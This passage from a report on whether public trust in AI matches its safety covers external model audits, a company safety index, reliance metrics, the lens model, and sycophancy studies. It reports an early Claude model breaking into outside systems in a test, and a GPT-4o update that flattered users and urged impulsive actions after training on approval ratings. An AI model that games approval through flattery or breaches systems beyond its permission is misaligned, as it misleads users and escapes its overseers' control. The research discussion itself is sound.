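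METR wrote this in March, when Anthropic did not yet know that an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems in January. The break-in happened in a test, not in public use, so it might not have changed METR's conclusion. But the episode is a reason to be careful with any argument that relies on a lack of known incidents.

Outside testers also need the developer's cooperation. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI did not get to test one new Claude model before its release. Outsiders who do get access may not reach their findings fully independently. AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their results before publishing their October analyses. This probably made both analyses more accurate, but they do not count as two independent confirmations.

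### The AI Safety Index

Other outsiders grade companies instead of models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026) covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five returned. Seven experts in AI and its governance then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

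| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
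| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Safety frameworks" are companies' published rules for managing severe risks, and "existential safety" covers their plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

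The scores mostly measure what companies do about safety rather than how much harm their products cause, and none of the 37 indicators is a rate of harm per use. A company can earn credit by publishing a whistleblowing policy or answering the institute's survey, neither of which changes its chatbot's replies.

The "current harms" domain comes closest to measuring product safety, though it relies largely on standard test sets and on the strength of safeguards. The institute itself thinks the domain probably understates real harm. It makes up only a sixth of the overall score, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both beat Meta on it, although Meta is well ahead of them overall. Any comparison between the index and trust in brands therefore depends on which score is used.

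The institute cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and it cannot always tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices private. It stopped collecting evidence eight weeks before Anthropic disclosed its first incidents, so Anthropic's leading score does not reflect them.

The publisher is also an advocacy organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its priorities affect what it measures. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Existential safety, the domain with the lowest grades, has the same weight as current harms. A patient who wants to know which chatbot gives the best medical advice would probably choose different weights.

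The experts set the grades, not the institute's staff, and the institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But it keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is almost certainly meaningless, but Anthropic and Mistral are much too far apart for rounding to explain the difference.

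### What this means for claims about trust

Any estimate of an AI system's safety has a wide margin of error and applies only to a particular use and a particular harm. A model's behavior in a hacking exercise is very weak evidence of whether it gives sound advice on ibuprofen. A claim that people trust "AI" too much or too little is too vague to check unless it specifies the system, the task and the harm.

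Even a specific claim can be impossible to check with too little data. The pollster's respondents guessed that two of a chatbot's next 100 answers about drug interactions would contain a dangerous mistake. If a test of 100 answers found ten such mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 5 and 18 per cent, which would suggest that the respondents were too optimistic. If the test found four, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. That range includes their guess, so the test couldn't show whether they were wrong.

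If a test of 1,000 answers found 40 mistakes, it would narrow the estimated error rate to roughly 3 to 5 per cent and show that the earlier guess was too low. Testing more answers would not help, though, if the test questions were unlike the ones patients ask.

People who think the public is too fearful need the same kind of evidence. If an executive points out that few cases of a product harming anyone have been recorded, that may only mean that nobody has looked.

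Showing that trust has drifted is easier than showing that a chatbot is safe, because researchers don't need to know its true failure rate. They can give it the same large test before and after trust rises. If the results match, the test shows no improvement that could explain the extra trust.

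## Calibrated trust and how it is measured

The idea that trust should match what a system can do comes from research on autopilots, factory controls and other automation, where both too much trust and too little have caused damaging failures. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the Royal Majesty, a cruise ship whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The paper also describes paper mill workers who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit.

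### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities "overtrust", which leads to misuse, as on the Royal Majesty. They call trust that falls short of those capabilities "distrust", which leads to disuse, as in the paper mills. Later researchers often replace "distrust" with "undertrust".

Calibration concerns the level of trust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems. Resolution is poor if people trust two systems about equally when one is far better than the other.

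Suppose system A is right 95 per cent of the time and system B 70 per cent, and people rely on each of them 80 per cent of the time.

| | System A | System B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it is right | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| How often people rely on it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Gap | 15 points too low | 10 points too high | 2.5 points too low |

These people look very well calibrated on average, but they underuse A, overuse B and cannot tell the two apart, so their resolution is zero. If someone secretly replaced A with B and people's trust never changed, it would also fail Jacovi and colleagues' test of whether trust is warranted.

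A national average can mislead in the same way. Suppose a chatbot gives sound advice 80% of the time. Two-fifths of the public think it is always right, two-fifths think it is right 60% of the time, and the remaining fifth think 80%. The average guess is 80% because the errors cancel out, yet four in five people are wrong by 20 percentage points. The people who think the chatbot is always right will follow its bad advice, and the doubters will ignore much of its good advice.

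To measure resolution, a pollster could ask people to guess the error rates of two chatbots whose error rates differ in tests, and see whether they guess a higher rate for the one that makes more errors.

Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. Functional specificity means trusting the parts of a system separately. A customer with high functional specificity would trust the insurer's chatbot on drug interactions but not on urgent symptoms. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as a system's capability changes. The woman who read an audit in March kept the same level of trust after the developer switched models in April, so her trust had low temporal specificity, through no fault of her own.

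It is tempting to conclude that people should rely on A exactly 95 per cent of the time and on B 70 per cent. In fact their beliefs about accuracy should match those figures, but how often they rely on a system should also depend on the alternatives. Suppose a user is right 75 per cent of the time without help and has no idea which of a system's answers are wrong. If she follows a system of accuracy a in a share q of cases, her chance of being right is:

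q × a + (1 − q) × 0.75

This rises steadily with q when a is above 0.75 and falls steadily when a is below 0.75. She should therefore always follow A and never B, which would make her right 85 per cent of the time on average. Following both systems 80 per cent of the time would make her right only 81 per cent of the time, and matching her reliance to each system's accuracy would raise that to about 83 per cent.

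### Measures of appropriate reliance

Most users do have some idea of which answers are wrong. To find out how good they are at this, researchers usually have people answer a question alone, show them the AI's advice and then let them change their answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two scores for such experiments:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the user corrects after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

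Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the user keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Here is an invented user who answers 100 yes-or-no questions:

| User's first answer | AI's advice | Questions | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

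Her relative AI reliance is 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent, and her relative self-reliance is 3 out of 10, or 30 per cent. She is good at accepting correct advice but bad at rejecting wrong advice. She ends with 79 right answers, more than the 70 she got alone but one fewer than the 80 she would have got by copying the AI every time.

An older method, which counts only final answers, would say she accepted right advice in 76 of 80 cases, or 95 per cent. That figure is inflated because in 60 of those cases she already had the right answer and merely agreed with the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the older method and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' method. Readers comparing results across experiments therefore have to check which method each one used.

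Neither method shows how well the user could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information. The baseline is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always following the human, which is 80 for our user. If the available information were enough to settle every disagreement correctly, the ideal decision-maker would score 90, missing only the ten questions that both the user and the AI got wrong.

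Guo and colleagues then separate two reasons for falling short. One is following the AI too often or too seldom. The other is following it on the wrong questions. Our user disagreed with the AI 30 times and followed it in 23 of those cases, though it was right in only 20. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI exactly 23 times would accept all 20 pieces of right advice and three pieces of wrong advice, and would score 87. The two losses are:

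Reliance loss = (ideal score − ideal score at the user's reliance level) ÷ (ideal score − baseline) = (90 − 87) ÷ (90 − 80) = 0.3

Discrimination loss = (ideal score at the user's reliance level − user's score) ÷ (ideal score − baseline) = (87 − 79) ÷ (90 − 80) = 0.8

The losses add up to more than 1 because she did worse than the baseline. She relies on the AI a little too much, but most of her loss comes from failing to spot which advice is bad. A campaign that persuaded her to trust AI less would not make her better at spotting bad advice.

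Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Almost all of the avoidable loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. The main calculation probably overstates what an ideal decision-maker would know, because it treats every pattern in the data as something a person could have known, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

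### Why questionnaires are a poor substitute

Questionnaires are much cheaper than these experiments, but they predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.43, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed advice. How often people follow advice also doesn't show whether the advice they follow is right.

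A trust questionnaire usually gives one score for a whole system, but appropriate reliance depends on accepting the system's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Two people can both give a chatbot top marks and still rely on it differently. If one accepts everything it says, his relative AI reliance is 100 per cent and his relative self-reliance is zero. If the other accepts what it says unless something looks wrong, and is good at noticing errors, she could score close to 100 per cent on both measures.

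Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that increasing trust, a common aim, can stop people rejecting a useful system. But to avoid overtrust, people need to be able to recognise reasons not to rely on the system, and a general willingness to rely on it does not give them that ability.

People's behaviour can even be the opposite of what their questionnaire scores suggest. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which participants who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53 per cent of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 19 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, though they say the idea needs further study.

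### Can people tell when an AI is wrong?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a well-known experiment comparing users' confidence in a language model's answers with the probabilities the model assigns to them. These probabilities roughly indicate how likely each answer is to be right, but users normally see only the text. In the experiment, 301 Americans each read 40 of a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, along with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

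They measured calibration by sorting the estimates into bands, such as 70 to 80 per cent, and comparing the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were actually right:

Expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of estimates in the band) × |average estimate − share right|

Someone who saw equal numbers of answers from systems A and B and gave every answer an 80 per cent chance of being right would have an error of only 2.5 percentage points, but her estimates would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues therefore added a measure of discrimination, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

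| Model | AUC of the model's own probabilities | AUC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants did only slightly better than chance, although the models had information that would have helped them. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. The AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies, a negligible difference.

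People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability, both calibration and discrimination improved, but participants' own answers did not. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right on 33 per cent of the questions and the model was right on 39 per cent. Outside an experiment they could have looked up the answer, which would have made accurate expressions of doubt more useful.

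These models are now old, and the researchers deliberately chose many questions that the models were unsure about. The models got 50 to 63 per cent of the questions right. Current models would do much better, so people's overconfidence in them may be smaller. But people may be no better at spotting the mistakes that remain, and rarer mistakes may be harder to learn from.

Other experiments have tested whether explanations help people reject bad advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only highlighted features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and the fall in self-reliance could be anywhere from 1 to 25 per cent, but the pattern suggests that examples made people more willing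 to accept advice whether or not it was right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder version of the same problem. Participants overrode wrong advice 40 per cent of the time without explanations and 38 per cent of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations still raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. This can happen without any improvement in people's judgement, because if an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will improve their average score.

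### Medical advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions from an online health service. Four physicians judged the answers, which the researchers sorted into high- and low-accuracy groups. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten replies without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

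| Reply | Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Share rated valid | Willingness to follow the advice, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI | 4.26 | 95% | 4.00 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 4.06 | 87% | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 81% | 3.68 |

The public trusted low-accuracy AI answers about as much as answers from doctors. Accurate AI answers scored a little higher than inaccurate ones on every measure, so readers may have been somewhat able to tell them apart. But the gap in trustworthiness was only 0.2 points, about a fifth of the typical spread between ratings. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three groups.

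The label "low accuracy" may make the answers sound worse than they were. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" accurate counted as low accuracy, so not every answer in the group was dangerous. The grading may also have been too harsh. Physicians who knew which replies came from an AI rated them lower than the doctors' replies, but six others who did not know found no significant difference. Some participants who trusted a "low-accuracy" answer may therefore have been closer to the truth than its grade suggests. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and people with a real symptom might read more carefully.

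### Telling people about a system's limits

One remedy is to tell users what a system gets wrong. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Each participant saw an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. The display showed scores for the likelihood of melanoma and the reliability of that prediction, along with a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and those with the best estimates earned a bonus.

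Before the task, some participants received only basic information. Others also saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or both. A final group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

Whether the examples showed the AI at its best or its worst made no detectable difference. The warning about altered photographs changed ratings of individual predictions, compared with basic information alone. Ventura and colleagues call this effect reliable in their abstract and inconsistent in their discussion, and it appeared for some measures of calibration but not others. On a 30-item trust questionnaire, the apparent effect of the warning disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between participants, such as their general tendency to trust AI.

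The questionnaire was also less sensitive to the AI's performance. Each participant saw one of five sets of photographs, and the AI made different mistakes on each set. The set they saw explained about 6 per cent of the variation in trust in individual predictions, but only 0.2 per cent of the variation in questionnaire scores.

Ventura and colleagues also report that the sets explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well people calibrated their trust in individual predictions, and they take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance, and that performance varied between the sets. Even if everyone had rated their trust at 70 out of 100 regardless of what they saw, the distance would still have differed from set to set.

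Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, although the researchers had expected it to. One likely reason is that participants never learned the true diagnoses, so they could not tell which predictions had been wrong. Many people who use AI for advice are in a similar position. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a mole, for example, may not find out for years whether it was right.

It is uncertain how far such results apply outside experiments. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust and found no field studies among them. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

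### Why accuracy is not safety

These experiments mostly compare trust with accuracy, which is the wrong standard for safety. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time may be excellent for one purpose and dangerous for another. A simple calculation shows how much the stakes matter.

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of a check that would catch the mistake. Relying on the answer without checking costs p × L on average, while checking costs c. Relying is therefore cheaper when p is less than c ÷ L. The figures below are invented, but plausible:

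| | Recipe | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong answer | 1% | 1% |
| Loss from acting on a wrong answer | £10 | £100,000 |
| Average loss from relying without a check | £0.10 | £1,000 |
| Cost of checking | £1 | £5 |
| Error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile | 10% | 0.005% |

It isn't worth spending £1 of someone's time checking the recipe to avoid an average loss of 10 pence. Checking the dose with a £5 call to a pharmacist avoids an average loss of £1,000. Skipping the call would make sense only if the system made no more than one mistake in 20,000 answers. Putting a price on an injury is crude, but the result doesn't depend on the exact price, because at a 1 per cent error rate the call is worthwhile whenever a wrong dose would do more than £500 of harm.

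The right choice also depends on whether anyone can check the system's answer. Suppose a traveller has to choose a dose immediately and cannot reach a pharmacist, and her own guess would be wrong one time in ten. Her average loss is £1,000 if she follows the system and £10,000 if she guesses. She should follow the system, although doing so would be a mistake if there were a pharmacy next door.

Mistakes also differ in severity. A medical chatbot that is 99 per cent accurate gives one dangerous answer in 200 if half of its mistakes are dangerous. A chatbot that is 95 per cent accurate gives one dangerous answer in 2,000 if one in a hundred of its mistakes is dangerous. People who trusted the first chatbot more would have good resolution for accuracy but poor resolution for safety.

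Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance count all mistakes equally, so they cannot detect this problem. Guo and colleagues' method can, because it scores decisions by their payoff, which lets a researcher assign a larger loss to a dangerous mistake. People also seem to take some account of the stakes. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people were less likely to over-rely on an AI when a correct answer mattered more.

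Low reliance on AI in medicine is therefore not necessarily undertrust. A person may correctly believe that a chatbot is right 99 per cent of the time and use it for recipes, but not for decisions about her daughter's medicine. If she told a pollster that she trusts AI with recipes but not with health, an analyst who looked only at the chatbot's accuracy would wrongly conclude that she trusts it too little.

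## How people infer safety from what they can see

Someone who asks a chatbot about a mole on her skin can read the answer, but she can't see how often the chatbot gets such questions wrong. She has to infer that from visible cues, such as the wording of the reply, the look of the app or a published test result. If she relies on cues that stay the same when the chatbot's safety changes, her trust can drift away from how safe it is.

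This way of thinking about judgement comes from research on perception in the 1920s and 1930s. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, building on an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider, compared cues to a lens through which people view something they cannot observe directly. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early application from 1955, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their inkblot test responses. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' real scores was 0.47, so even trained judges' estimates typically accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in scores.

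### Four steps between safety and an impression of it

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) applies the lens to AI in its Trustworthiness Assessment Model. In this model, nobody, including the developer, can measure a system's actual trustworthiness perfectly. People judge it accurately only if the cues are relevant and available, and people detect them and use them correctly. The insurer's chatbot, which misses one emergency in ten, shows what can go wrong at each step.

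Relevance is how closely a cue is related to trustworthiness. The chatbot's miss rate is highly relevant to whether someone with a tight chest should rely on it. A human-like manner may have no relevance, because a developer can give one to even a bad system. Schlicker and colleagues also consider a brand's popularity a less relevant cue.

Availability is whether people have access to the cue. If the insurer keeps the miss rate to itself, customers cannot take it into account.

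Detection is whether people notice the evidence. Customers may overlook the miss rate if the insurer publishes it on a page they can reach only through a faint link. Time pressure and emotion also affect what people notice, and a man who fears he is having a heart attack is unlikely to look for the AI's test results.

Utilisation is whether people interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. A customer who reads that the chatbot catches 90 per cent of emergencies may think that is excellent, as it would be in an exam. Research that Schlicker and colleagues cite suggests that lay people give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale tests.

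Fewer customers remain after each step. Suppose the insurer publishes the miss rate, one customer in ten opens the page, and half of those understand the number. Only 5 per cent of customers then judge the chatbot by the best available cue, and the rest use something else.

Many cues come from other people rather than from the system. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues. Examples are colleagues' opinions, certificates and official statements. They save effort, since few people could test a medical chatbot themselves, but information can get lost as it passes from one person to the next. The insurer's chatbot fails in only 0.1 per cent of conversations, because most are not about emergencies. If the developer gives the insurer only that figure, and the insurer tells customers that the chatbot is 99.9 per cent reliable, nobody has lied. But the customers don't learn how often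 it fails in emergencies, which is the number that mattered to Daniel.

The model also makes trustworthiness depend on the person. In one of Schlicker and colleagues' examples, a system detects melanoma with 95 per cent accuracy on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin. A light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient who both require 90 per cent should reach opposite conclusions, so a gap in trust between groups is not always a mistake. But under this definition, a system also becomes more trustworthy when people lower their standards, even though its rate of missed melanomas stays the same. Claims about drift therefore need a fixed standard of safety.

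The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It is mainly useful for finding out why people's trust in an AI doesn't match how safe it is. Companies may not publish test results, people may not see them, or people may not know how to read them, and each problem needs a different fix.

### The lens model equation

Brunswik's successors turned the lens into an equation that shows how much each weakness costs. Imagine that a researcher asks someone to rate the safety of 50 chatbots, records the cues that each one displays, and measures how often each gives dangerous answers. The researcher then fits two linear formulas to the same cues. One predicts the chatbots' measured safety and the other predicts the person's ratings. The equation is:

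r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the correlation between the person's ratings and measured safety. A perfect judge would score 1, and someone guessing at random would score about 0.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the person gives most weight to the cues that really go with safety.
- Re is how well the cues, taken together, predict measured safety.
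- Rs is how well the cues predict the person's ratings. It is high when the person uses the cues consistently.
- C is the correlation between the parts of safety and of the ratings that the formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for example, the person has noticed something useful that the researcher did not record.

C is usually small. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average of 0.08 and leave it out of their analysis. With C set to zero, r is simply G × Re × Rs. The inputs below are illustrative, not measurements of real chatbots or users:

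| | Weak cues | Better cues |
|---|---|---|
| G, match between the person's weights and the right ones | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Re, how well the cues predict safety | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Rs, consistency | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| r, accuracy of the safety ratings | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The person is equally consistent in both cases, but their ratings account for about 3 per cent of the variation in safety in the first case and 25 per cent in the second. Setting C to 0.08 would change the results only slightly, to 0.21 and 0.52.

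The equation also shows that public education can achieve only so much, because training can't extract information about safety that the cues don't contain. If a campaign taught people to weigh the weak cues perfectly, G would rise from 0.4 to 1, but their accuracy would rise only to 0.45, which is still lower than that of people who weigh better cues imperfectly.

Experts face this limit too. In one study from Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann's review, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their judgements and how long the patients lived was almost exactly zero.

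Like any correlation, r measures only whether people rank systems correctly. If someone overestimated the safety of all 50 chatbots by the same amount, r would not change, so a high r shows good resolution but not good calibration.

Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026) raise a different objection in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, which is that the equation gives each person one fixed set of weights, whereas people learn from feedback and switch between cues. Other psychologists doubt that people weigh and add up many cues, and think they often rely on only the best one. These criticisms apply to the equation as an account of how people think. It can still describe how accurate their judgements are, and Scholten and colleagues accept that linear formulas fit such judgements well.

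### Which cues deserve to be believed

Developers choose most of the cues that users see. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call a cue warranted if it meets three conditions. The developer must use it truthfully, it must reflect the system's real ability, purpose or way of working, and it must lead the intended users to trust the system about as much as they should. Here is how a published failure rate and a polished interface compare:

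| Condition | Published failure rate | Polished interface |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Met if the developer reports its tests honestly | Usually met, since good design is not a lie |
| Relevance | Met for the tasks and harms that the tests covered | Not met |
| Calibration | Met only if users understand the figure | Not met, because the interface can stay the same while the model gets worse |

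The failure rate can therefore be a warranted cue, but it isn't always one. Liao and Sundar expect a cue to produce well-calibrated trust when users are able and motivated to think it through, or when it doesn't trigger a misleading rule of thumb. Numbers can trigger one, because some people take the mere presence of figures as a sign that a system is intelligent, just as some take the presence of an explanation as a sign that it is capable. For them, a page of statistics might raise trust even if the statistics were bad.

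A polished interface may be a sign of quality if the companies that can afford good design can also afford accurate models. But this depends on good design being expensive. If AI tools let anyone produce a professional-looking medical app in an afternoon, polish will become a weaker sign of quality, and people who learned to associate the two will be slow to notice.

People pay attention to appearance. Liao and Sundar cite a survey of 2,500 people about how they judge websites, in which people mentioned the look of the design more often than any other cue. The survey is about two decades old and concerns websites, but a person opening an unfamiliar chatbot has much the same problem of judging it from what they can see.

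To discourage deception, Liao and Sundar recommend cues that take substantial resources to produce, such as thorough documentation and certification by an established review board. They borrow the idea from evolutionary biology, where a signal is reliable if only animals with the desired quality can produce it. Their criterion is looser because it counts any investment a developer makes in the cue. A beautiful interface would also meet it, though it shows only that the developer has a large budget. An audit is more informative because a dangerous system is more likely to fail it, however much its developer spends.

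### Flattery as a cue

Users find a chatbot's manner hard to ignore because they see it in every reply. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at telling which answers were right. Flattery also appears to affect trust. Researchers call it sycophancy when a system tends to agree with users or praise them excessively.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions, on average, 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. The result held up when the researchers used other people's judgements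 as the standard. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so current rates may differ.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, meaning that they had registered their plans in advance, with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did. The figures show the estimated effect of an endorsing reply compared with a critical one, in points on seven-point scales:

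| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

Participants trusted the flattering adviser more, rated its replies higher and were more willing to consult it again. Many described it as objective, fair or honest, although it only endorsed what they had done. In the imagined conflicts this is clearly upward drift, because participants put more trust in advice that most outside observers would have considered wrong.

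The real conflicts are harder to interpret because nobody independent judged who was at fault, so the flattering chatbot may have been right about some of them. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference in trust could come from people losing trust in a critical chatbot rather than gaining trust in a flattering one. Either way, a developer who wanted higher trust scores would have a reason to make its chatbot more agreeable.

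A friendly tone mattered much less than agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared replies written in a warm, human-like style with replies in a neutral, machine-like one, and found no significant difference in how much the two styles changed people's view of the conflict. Making a chatbot sound colder is therefore unlikely to protect its users.

Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought the same reply came from a person, by about half a point for ability and a full point for integrity. But there was no significant difference in how much the reply influenced the two groups. The low trust in AI that many surveys report may therefore do little to protect people from its advice.

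### An update that users liked

Developers also have to infer quality from cues, including user approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version, it said, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

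OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

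Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the new version:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on checks by expert testers | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

None of the automated tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company relied on users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

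The experts' concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. OpenAI gives no figures for how much users liked the update or how many it harmed. Still, the company had little reason to invent a story in which it overruled its own testers, and the episode shows that even before a release, users can like an update that experts have concerns about.

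OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

### Why approval becomes a worse guide when developers aim for it

Approval is a somewhat useful cue. Users tend to dislike wrong or unhelpful answers, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also like to hear that they are right, so a chatbot can win approval by being better or by being more flattering.

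A simple model shows what follows. Suppose that versions of a chatbot differ in quality, Q, and in flattery, F, and that the two are unrelated. Users' approval is Q + F. If flattery does no harm, safety depends only on Q. If flattery does as much harm as it wins approval, safety is Q − F. In the second case the correlation between approval and safety is:

(variance of Q − variance of F) ÷ (variance of Q + variance of F)

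The result depends on whether the versions differ more in quality or in flattery. The variances here are invented:

| Variance of quality | Variance of flattery | Correlation if flattery is harmless | Correlation if flattery is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.45 | −0.60 |

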